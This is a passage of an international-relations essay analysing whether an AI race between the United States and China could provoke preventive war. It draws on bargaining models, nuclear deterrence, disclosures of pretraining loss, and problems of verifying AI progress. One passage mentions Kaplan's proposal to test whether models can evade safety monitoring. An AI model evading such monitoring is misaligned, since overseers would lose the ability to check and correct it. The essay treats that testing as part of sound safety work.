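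In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller lists four advantages that AGI's advocates have said it could give a state: military and cyber power that no other state could withstand, a defense against even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's politics. Either of the first two would be a larger shift in power than any in the historical cases.

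In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) turn this belief into an argument against racing. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states act rationally to survive, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers, because the advantage each state hopes to win is also a reason to stop its rival from winning it. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

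Katzke and Futerman take their assumption about decisive advantage from the people who favor a race, so their argument applies to those people even if the assumption is false. But it doesn't establish how large the shift in power would be.

### Why nuclear weapons would limit an AI lead

James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, doubts that AI will shift power this much. In his chapter in the Perry World House collection, he argues that AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

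Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, but has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon infers from this that even massive economic growth from AI would not enable a state to take territory from a nuclear power.

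To change this, AI would have to take away the rival's ability to retaliate. One way would be a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons. The attacker would need to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also add decoys and move its weapons at random. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon cites, argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable on any computer.

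A cyberattack on the rival's command systems might disable its weapons for a while, but the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the rival's government before the systems recovered. States can also isolate these systems from outside networks much more carefully than they do now.

The other way would be a nearly perfect missile defense, which Fearon considers even harder. A rival could overwhelm it with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

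Fearon expects AI to matter in conventional war. The first state to use it well might seize disputed territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. Better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Overall, Fearon guesses that AI would favor defenders, because attackers must expose themselves to cross ground. If both sides feared hidden cyber intrusions, each might also be less confident that it could carry out a complicated attack.

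Nuclear weapons affect the terms a lagging state would have to accept as well as its risk of being invaded. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can prevail. A lagging state could therefore refuse demands that threatened its vital interests, even after its conventional forces had fallen far behind. It would have less to fear from waiting, and so less reason to fight now. It could still have to make concessions on issues it cared about less than its rival did.

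Fearon leaves out powers such as near-universal mind control, on the grounds that anyone who assumes AI has unlimited abilities can justify any policy, including the immediate destruction of all AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a reason to be less sure of Fearon's conclusion, but it doesn't support a confident prediction of decisive advantage.

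### How quickly power would shift

An AI lead could grow unusually fast if AI systems took over AI research. Better systems would help design their successors, better chips and better ways of making chips, and each improvement would speed up the next. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. They cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling up and states do not agree to slow down.

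Better software does not change the odds of a war until armed forces can use it. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a new weapon still needs factories, trained people and thousands of small decisions, many of them contested. Mueller assumes that major economies and militaries will need more than a few years to integrate AGI after it arrives.

Such delays could make a large shift less dangerous by splitting the fall in the lagging state's chance of winning into smaller steps that concessions can offset. Clark reads the RAND paper in a similar way: rivals may feel they have time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, but a preventive attack becomes more likely if AI improves itself and its military effects follow quickly.

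But slow adoption gives the lagging state a warning. A government that learned of its rival's AGI years before the resulting weapons were ready could attack while the military balance still favored it. Even a slow shift can cause a war if it lasts long enough.

### A lead of a few months

In late 2026, the best Chinese models were months behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) and found that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity, which bears more directly on military power. Neither estimate covers unreleased models.

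In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones too close together for either to exploit a lead. They also expect the leading state to be unsure how far ahead it is and how long its lead will last, which would make it more cautious.

In the earlier illustration, the length of the lead can decide whether the lagging state fights. Suppose its chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.38 next period and return to 0.5 one period later. The leading state can hand over the entire flow now. Next period it can take the entire flow, because the lagging state would rather wait for its recovery than fight at its worst odds. Peace is then worth up to 4.24 to the lagging state (1 now, 0 next period, and a present value of 3.24 from the recovery onward), which is more than the 4 it would get from war. If the lead lasts for two periods,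 peace is worth at most 3.92 and the lagging state fights.

A period here is the time the leading state needs to turn its advantage into better terms. Three months is probably too short for that if armies take years to adopt new technology. But if AI sped up research tenfold, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years did before. The leading state might then pull further ahead before its rival could catch up.

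It is also unclear why the gap is so small. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published two months later, an unnamed American official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

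If the official is right, the present gap may be a poor guide to the future. The United States could lengthen its lead by restricting access to its best models, and China would then face a power shift that the United States had deliberately caused. Such restrictions would achieve much less if Chinese developers could keep up without distillation. Rendall and colleagues also mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

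### Whether an attack could stop it

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

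The number of targets depends on how developers build AGI. If it requires a few enormous data centers, attacking them would be closer to Israel's bombing of single reactors in Iraq and Syria. The RAND paper, as Clark quotes it, recommends dispersed and redundant data centers for this reason. Better algorithms could eventually make the largest sites less important. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will probably be able to build superintelligence with widely available hardware in the long run. An attack on data centers would then delay development less than it would now.

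A state that is desperate enough will attack even if it is likely to fail. In the earlier illustration, a lagging state that expected its chance of winning to fall by 0.12 attacked only if it was at least 76% sure of stopping its rival's growth. If the state is instead certain that its rival will gain a decisive advantage and leave it with nothing, peace is worth at most 1, all of today's flow. A successful attack is worth 4 and a failed one −0.5, so the state attacks if the chance of success is better than one in three.

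### The risk of nuclear war

Large attacks would also be extremely dangerous for the attacker. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is too extensive for a state to cripple with a few small strikes, and that a larger assault would risk nuclear retaliation. Much the same is true of an attack on China.

Covert sabotage and cyberattacks require far less of the attacker. Mueller observes that when an attack requires little, a state has little reason not to try it, even if it will probably fail. An attacker that expects to remain hidden may not fear retaliation either. But attacks small enough to hide may do too little damage to change the outcome, and they could escalate if the victim discovered who was responsible.

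Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

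The illustration shows how much the expected shift matters. As before, suppose an attack is worth 4 to the lagging state if it stays limited, but now it could also lead to nuclear war. The table gives the highest chance of nuclear war at which the lagging state would still attack.

| What the lagging state expects if it does not attack | If nuclear war is worth 0 to it | If nuclear war is worth −10 to it |
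|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning falls by 0.12 | 12% | 3% |
| Its rival gains a decisive advantage and leaves it with nothing | 75% | 21% |

A value of −10 means nuclear war would be as bad for the state as receiving the entire flow forever would be good. A government might consider it much worse. At −100, even a state certain it would be dominated would accept only a 3% risk of nuclear war. Nuclear weapons are therefore a strong reason for peace, but a less reliable one if leaders think losing the AI race would be nearly as bad as nuclear war.

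### What each side expects the other to do

States have mostly attacked, or considered attacking, the nuclear programs of governments they already regarded as enemies. The United States and China are rivals, but it is not clear that either sees the other's AI as a threat like an enemy's nuclear program.

Mueller points out that China's leaders might not want to stop American progress. They could let American companies build AGI first, copy it, and then try to use it better. An attack would interfere with that plan, while espionage would help it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control and use an AGI that belonged to a private company.

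According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States has conditionally allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips, which are useful for advanced AI. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would probably be less willing to let its rival buy the hardware.

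American statements are more alarming than American policy. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States build a lead and then negotiate a safety agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not start a preventive war first, and would later either accept the American terms or be disarmed with acceptable losses. A Chinese government that took such plans seriously would have reason to expect harsh demands from a stronger United States.

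### Fighting to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash find war more likely once a state already has AGI. A state with a monopoly on AGI will lose its advantage when its rival catches up, so in this case it has the role of the lagging state.

A variation on the illustration shows why such a state might fight. Suppose a temporary lead has raised its chance of winning to 0.8, but its rival will restore even odds next period. War now is worth 10 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 7. If the leading state keeps the peace, it can take the entire flow this period, but it will keep only 0.6 per period after that, even if it makes all the offers. Peace is therefore worth 6.4 in total, so it fights. A brief lead can thus reassure the state that is behind while tempting the leader to attack before its advantage disappears. In this situation, news that the rival is about to catch up could provoke war.

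A state with AGI would also know from experience what the technology can do, while a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly has to act on a forecast. The state with AGI might also be able to use it in the attack. These differences could make a war to protect a monopoly more likely, but that still depends on how much damage war does. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.2 per period instead of 0.1, the state with the monopoly would get 6 from fighting and 7.3 from peace, so it would prefer peace.

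If Fearon is right, AGI would not give a state close to an 80% chance of defeating a nuclear-armed rival with tolerable losses. The American nuclear monopoly ended without a war, but this is only weak evidence of restraint because the United States expected the monopoly to last longer.

### Acting on beliefs about AI

Mueller argues that the risk of war depends more on what leaders expect from AGI than on how fast AI is really progressing. According to the RAND paper Clark quotes, a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last.

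Exercises with human players offer some evidence for this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to AGI's development. Participants who thought that AGI gave an advantage to the first state to get it recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in a role-playing game about the AI race sometimes turn to military action when they think they are falling behind, to keep the leader from deploying a transformative AI. Players who risk nothing may be more willing to attack than real leaders, so these games are better evidence of how people reason than of how often states would fight.

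Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because leaders who understand how powerful AI might become can prepare for it but may also become more willing to attack a rival that is developing it.

Some policy analysts already take the possibility seriously. In August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, published *Superpowers and AGI* with the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. Stokes examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops, and does not assume that AGI automatically brings dominance. But if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first, Stokes thinks the American government should consider extreme measures, including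 military strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes wants the United States to begin preparing drills.

Stokes's report calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, as quoted by the French technology site Developpez. The proposal resembles the model in which a lagging state watches a rival's program and attacks when success seems close. The United States would have to recognize a surprise breakthrough in time and be confident that it was real. Mazarr doubts that either country would have that kind of intelligence.

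## How much of a rival's AI progress can a state see, and would the leader show it?

A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI breakthrough would first have to know that one was coming. It can track data center construction, chip supplies and the performance of released models. Unreleased models, new training methods and secret military uses are much harder to observe.

### What outsiders can see

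A large data center is difficult to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and the power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips are inside. From that, an observer can estimate the most computation a developer could do there. Developers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. If a site has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second in practice, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs in 29 days. But the site would look much the same from above if the chips spent those 29 days answering customers' questions.

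A state can estimate a developer's computing power well and still misjudge its progress. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Outsiders had generally assumed more, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which a developer can adopt without constructing new buildings.

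Better training data is just as hard to see from outside. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and improvements in the models themselves made it 3.7 times more efficient. These runs were at least a million times smaller than those of the leading companies, where the proportions may be different.

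Released models give better evidence because a rival can test them. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 in March 2026. Public scores like these can also show a change in the pace of progress. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), used them to argue that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of the four capability measures it examined. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

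A rival can therefore follow the general trend, but with a delay, because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. A delay of a few months hides more when progress is fast. The improvement from one model to the next is also hard to measure. GPT-5.3 Codex scored about one point higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, but the uncertainty around each score was several points wide.

Benchmarks reveal even less about military power. They do not measure whether an army has built a model into its targeting or cyber operations, and most developers are private companies whose ties to the government are unclear. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest (2026), points out that America's adversaries might overestimate these ties. After DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently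 treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

### The same level, two different futures

The events of late 2026 show how little one can learn about an AI trajectory from a single measurement. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before further training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of a word), as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A lower loss means better prediction, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and one that gave it 47% would have a loss of 0.76.

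OpenAI measured its models' loss, or prediction error, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. According to 苏 (2026), in *OpenAI又想叫暂停* ("OpenAI wants to call a halt again"), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and fell below 0.8 with the GPT-6 generation. At about 0.76, OpenAI's researchers saw a model solve one difficult mathematical problem after another. Pachocki expects that a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 will bring new abilities that nobody can yet foresee.

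METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, then calculated how fast the loss was falling. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast.

If a government learned only that a rival's best model had a loss of 0.76, it couldn't tell whether the rival would reach Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months, at the faster rate, or in around three years, at the older rate. A lagging state might be able to accept the slower shift but not the faster one.

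The measure also has no fixed relation to ability. Text is never perfectly predictable, so the loss has a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. OpenAI acknowledges that small reductions in loss could bring large jumps in intelligence as models approach this minimum (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*).

### What could a rival government infer?

In the slow-or-fast example, the lagging state initially put the chance of fast growth at 0.3 and would fight if its estimate rose above about 0.47. Evidence like OpenAI's would raise the estimate that far if the state thought such evidence was just over twice as likely under lasting fast growth as under slow growth. A reasonable analyst could put that ratio above or below two.

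Whether the recent rate of progress will last depends on why the loss began to fall faster. In a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the simplest explanation is a one-time recovery. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If so, the faster rate will not last. Pachocki also attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and more computing power, and only a small part to AI's own contributions. But he thinks AI could help produce a series of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, in which case progress would be faster than the recent rate suggests.

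The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the acceleration is partly a measurement error, and OpenAI admits that its sample of test data is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts that measurement error explains the result. It adds that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models improved greatly through other kinds of training. A foreign analyst who could see only the loss would have thought that OpenAI had stalled.

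Anthropic made the same objection when it published its own loss figures on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it is incomplete and easy to game as a basis for limits. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from what succeeds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* on the technology site Paktechstan, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

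Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A low loss would therefore still alarm a rival, but a high one would not prove to it that the leading state was weak. The rival also cannot use the two companies' loss curves to find out which is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own data and only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Data on AI companies' algorithmic progress would be more informative about the future. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) asks companies to publish detailed measurements of this progress so that outsiders can judge whether AI research is likely to speed itself up. Foreign governments could use the same data to judge whether they were about to face a large power shift.

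Chinese readers learned of OpenAI's figures almost immediately. 机器之心's *刚刚，OpenAI首次公开预训练核心指标* (2026) appeared at 6:45 a.m. on 23 November in Beijing, when it was still the 22nd in the United States. The financial news service 财联社 covered Anthropic's disclosures just as quickly in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026). The Tencent article by 苏 reports doubts about OpenAI's motives, including the suspicion that the company proposed common limits to buy itself time.

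These reactions come from journalists and commentators. No response by the Chinese government or armed forces to the loss figures is publicly known, so outsiders can't tell whether officials saw the figures as evidence of a coming power shift, as an argument between two companies, or as nothing worth attention.

### Reasons to show a capability and reasons to hide it

As companies, OpenAI and Anthropic weighed different risks from those a government would. Pachocki wrote that publishing the data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but that shared safety measures were more urgent. He did not discuss whether doing so might frighten a foreign government. Companies can therefore reveal a country's lead in AI without any decision by its leaders.

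A government that did control the information would have to choose whether to reveal it. Brendan Green and Austin Long studied this choice in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), using Cold War evidence about clandestine military capabilities, which lose much of their value once an enemy knows about them. Revealing one can deter a rival or gain influence in peacetime, but it also gives the rival a chance to prepare a defense. Green and Long argue that states are more willing to reveal a capability if they have others that could do the same job and if the rival would struggle to counter it.

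This suggests that states would reveal some AI capabilities and hide others. If an AI system had found a way into a rival's military networks, revealing how would let the rival fix the vulnerability. A high score on a general benchmark would not help the rival defend itself in any obvious way, so the leading state could publicize it without losing much military advantage.

The risk of preventive attack gives a leading state another reason for secrecy. It would like its rival to think that the leader is already strong but growing slowly. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller considers both hiding AI facilities, so that an attacker cannot be confident of destroying them, and using transparency to reassure a rival. Doing both would be difficult, because a state that hides its data centers to survive an attack also makes it harder to prove that its rival has no reason to attack.

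### What silence reveals

Being able to stay silent may not protect the leading state. In the slow-or-fast example, suppose the leader can prove how fast it is growing, and its rival knows this. If the rival drew no conclusion from silence, it would need an offer of 0.85 to keep the peace. A slow-growing leader could then do better by proving its growth rate, because it would have to offer only 0.58.

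All slow-growing states would therefore disclose, and the lagging state would conclude that any silent rival must be growing fast. Economists call this unraveling. No possible offer would then satisfy the lagging state, so it would attack. The chance of war would rise from zero to 30%, even though the fast-growing state revealed nothing.

The slow-growing state gains 0.27 by disclosing, far less than the fast-growing one loses.

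A slow-growing state will not always have real evidence to convince its rival that its growth is slow, perhaps because the available tests are too easy to cheat. The next table shows what happens as such evidence becomes available more often. As before, the lagging state starts out believing the chance of fast growth is 0.3.

| Chance that a slow-growing state can prove it | Offer needed from a silent state | Chance of war | Share of wars against slow-growing states |
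|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0% | no wars |
| 25% | 0.91 | 0% | no wars |
| 50% | 0.995 | 0% | no wars |
| 60% | 1.05 | 58% | 48% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 44% | 32% |
| 100% | 1.48 | 30% | 0% |

When the chance that a slow-growing rival can prove its growth is slow is at most about 51%, the lagging state stays at peace with silent rivals because they may simply lack proof. Just above that point, it attacks every silent rival, including slow-growing ones that could not prove their case. The chance of war jumps to 64%, then falls as proof becomes easier to provide. Verification that works for only some states could therefore be more dangerous than perfect verification or none at all.

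The result reverses if the lagging state was already suspicious enough to attack, as it was when it put the chance of fast growth at 0.6. Even a method that worked half the time would then lower the chance of war from 100% to 80%.

Silence about AI progress is currently not very informative, because companies have commercial reasons to keep secrets. IT之家 notes that AI companies usually do not reveal how much computation they use, and that McCandlish conceded that doing so would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. But each disclosure makes the silence of other companies look a little more deliberate. After OpenAI published its loss figures, Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. Anthropic did so twelve days after OpenAI. Kaplan describes this as responding in kind, which differs from being forced to disclose, but similar pressure between governments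 could make secrecy harder to maintain.

### When proof exposes a weakness

A state with nothing to hide about its growth might still refuse to open its laboratories. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arming is wasteful, as war is, but an agreement to limit arms needs enough monitoring to rule out cheating. Inspectors who see that much may also learn where the other side's forces are, how good they are and how to defeat them, so there is often no level of monitoring that is both sufficient and safe.

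Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's dealings with inspectors after the Gulf War, in great-power competition in the 1920s and 1930s, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over the past two centuries.

In the slow-or-fast example, even a little exposure could be enough to keep the leading state silent. Suppose that proving its slow growth also revealed weaknesses that permanently raised its rival's chance of winning. For each percentage point, the leading state would lose 0.01 of the benefits in every period, or 0.1 in total. The proof is worth 0.27 to the leading state, so it would rather stay silent if the rival's chance rose by more than 2.7 percentage points.

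A slow-growing state would accept far more exposure if silence meant war. Peace with proof is worth 6 to it before subtracting the harm from exposure, and war is worth 4, so it would give up as much as 20 percentage points. If exposure would take between 2.7 and 20 points, either silence or disclosure can therefore sustain itself. When nobody discloses, the lagging state does not find silence suspicious, so the slow-growing state has no need to disclose. But if slow-growing states do disclose, silence means war, so they must keep disclosing. Two countries with identical technology could settle into either pattern, depending on what they had come to expect of each other.

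### Why AI is a hard case

This problem is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask how easily an inspector can distinguish a technology's military version from its civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. When the two versions look alike, inspectors need more intrusive access to find a violation. When the technology is used everywhere, that access exposes many other secrets. An agreement is hardest to reach when both conditions hold.

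Their 2025 chapter in the Perry World House collection puts AI in this "dead zone." Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and requires facilities that outsiders can recognize. An AI model that helps a company find flaws in its own software could also help an army attack someone else's, and the two uses may run on the same chips. To check that a country was not developing military AI, inspectors might have to look into its leading companies, research laboratories and armed forces.

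Cheap improvements make the task even harder. As in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming, the less a secret program costs, the more reliably a rival must detect it to deter it. A secret reactor takes years to build, but a developer might improve a model's military abilities with a new algorithm in a data center it already runs, at a small fraction of the cost of a separate weapons program. To deter such an improvement, inspectors would have to catch almost every attempt, which would require the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse.

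### Proving compliance without revealing everything

Verification may be more feasible if it confirms only that a state is keeping to a limit. Suppose the two states agree on a limit under which the lagging state's chance of winning can fall by at most 0.06 next period. An inspector reports only that the leading state has complied. If the lagging state thinks any fall between zero and 0.06 is equally likely, it will accept an offer of 0.67.

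A leading state whose growth would cause a fall of only 0.02 could have offered 0.58 if it had proved this, so it gives up an extra 0.09 by keeping the details private. Leaks would not lead to war either, because even a fall of exactly 0.06 would require an offer of only 0.94. The difficulty is finding something that inspectors can measure and that actually limits growth.

Computation is the obvious thing to limit, because an inspector can count chips and check how a data center uses them without reading the developer's algorithms. But McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the limit would have to be low. Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers begin at 10²⁵ FLOPs, a tenth of the threshold it used to favor. The data center in the earlier calculation could complete a run of that size in three days, and a site with a tenth as many chips could do it in 29, so inspectors would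 have many more sites to watch.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong worries that this undermines most proposals for international agreements that depend on monitoring computation. Another user replied that the claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, and that the largest ones may have used more computation. There is also some reason to think large training runs would remain worth monitoring. Davidson notes that many new algorithms help little in small runs but much more in large ones. A limit on large runs would therefore slow the developer's use of them, even if inspectors never learned what the algorithms were.

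A limit on pretraining loss would have a different weakness, because models can become more capable without reducing their loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models with the same loss, scores on the capabilities index rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the most advanced models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, an inspector could truthfully report full compliance while the leading state continued to pull ahead at about half its former speed.

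Kaplan wants developers to measure more than loss. According to Faisal, his proposal combines a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that outsiders cannot use. The proposal would cover reinforcement learning and unreleased models, the largest gaps in the loss figures.

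But these measures would also be the most revealing. A rival that received the score every few months could plot the trajectory, and the measure of research speed comes close to showing directly whether growth is slow or fast. Auditors could reduce the exposure by publishing only whether a model was within a limit. Kaplan designed the system for companies that want to coordinate on safety, and it would need changes to work between rival states. China would have little reason to trust auditors who answered only to American companies, and the United States would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors examine its best models.

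Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that would make military AI systems recognizable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts and to markets closed to non-members. Inspectors could then look for military systems without searching every civilian laboratory, which would make monitoring more effective and less intrusive.

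Such a system would help a lagging state see how quickly its rival's armed forces were adopting AI, which is a closer measure of the balance of power than any benchmark score. It would not reveal how fast the underlying civilian models were improving. That would protect the leading state's secrets, but the leader could still convert a large civilian lead into military power later. The cartel would have to make that conversion slow, or at least visible early enough for the other side to respond without attacking.

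## What could keep the peace once the lead is known?

Suppose the lagging state knows that its rival's AI is improving fast enough to make an attack worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, the lagging state attacked over a 0.12 fall in its chance of winning, which left the leading state with 4 instead of the 6 it would have had in peace. The leading state should therefore accept a considerable sacrifice to make the shift smaller or less frightening.

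### Bargaining over power itself

In most models of war, states bargain over territory or money and take their future strength as given. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the leading state does not offer its rival some of that strength. In the model, two states with no secrets from each other also bargain over military resources, which bring no benefit in themselves but determine who would win a war. They bargain in each of two periods and never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. A state cannot credibly promise to be generous later, but it can scrap its battleships now so that it cannot use them to demand more.

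The leading state can keep the peace by giving up only part of its growth. In the illustration, the lagging state will accept a fall of up to about 0.067, so a leading state whose AI would cause a fall of 0.12 must give up a little under half of that shift.

States have made such bargains. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had a bigger economy and planned a fleet "second to none." In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their fleets, which meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, France, Germany and their partners went further by putting two industries essential to war under a common authority that could monitor them and impose fines. Germany's economy could then grow while its neighbors kept track of its military potential.

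It is hard to tell how many wars these agreements prevented. The members of the coal and steel community also wanted a trading zone, and the interwar naval treaties did not stop Germany's later rise. But Chadefaux points out that the most successful bargains may leave no record, because a state that expects its growth to provoke a war may quietly decide not to grow.

### Why AI is harder to trade than battleships

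A state cannot always give up exactly the right amount of power. Chadefaux gives the example of a first nuclear weapon, which a state either has or does not have. If the leading state concedes too little, its rival still attacks, and if it concedes too much, it becomes the one with reason to fear the future. Sharing AI raises this problem because a state that hands over a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, hands over the whole model and cannot take it back. A state can more easily adjust how much it slows its own AI development.

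Slowing down also means giving up some of AI's civilian benefits. Suppose rapid progress would bring the leading state extra benefits of this kind in every later period, unless it slowed down or lost a war. It would rather slow down than fight if those benefits were worth less than about 0.44 per period, almost half of everything the two states are dividing. If they were worth more, it would choose to fight.

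When the same asset provides both wealth and power, a difference in patience can also cause war. Suppose two states divide territory in each of two periods, with the lagging state making the offers. Each has an even chance of winning a war now, but each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the whole territory's value for one period by fighting. The lagging state is declining so fast that its chance of winning in the second period will be only the fourth power of the share it holds in the first, so holding half the territory would give it a 6% chance. If it values both periods equally, it needs at least 64% of the territory now to prefer peace. A leading state that also values both periods equally would concede up to 72%, since its growth will let it take much of this back later, so they can avoid war. A leading state that cares only about the present would concede at most 60%, so they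 fight.

Chadefaux suggests that autocratic leaders may be more patient than democratic ones, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy an especially dangerous pair. China and the United States would fit this description if China were falling behind in AI. This is a conjecture, however, because a government's patience is hard to measure.

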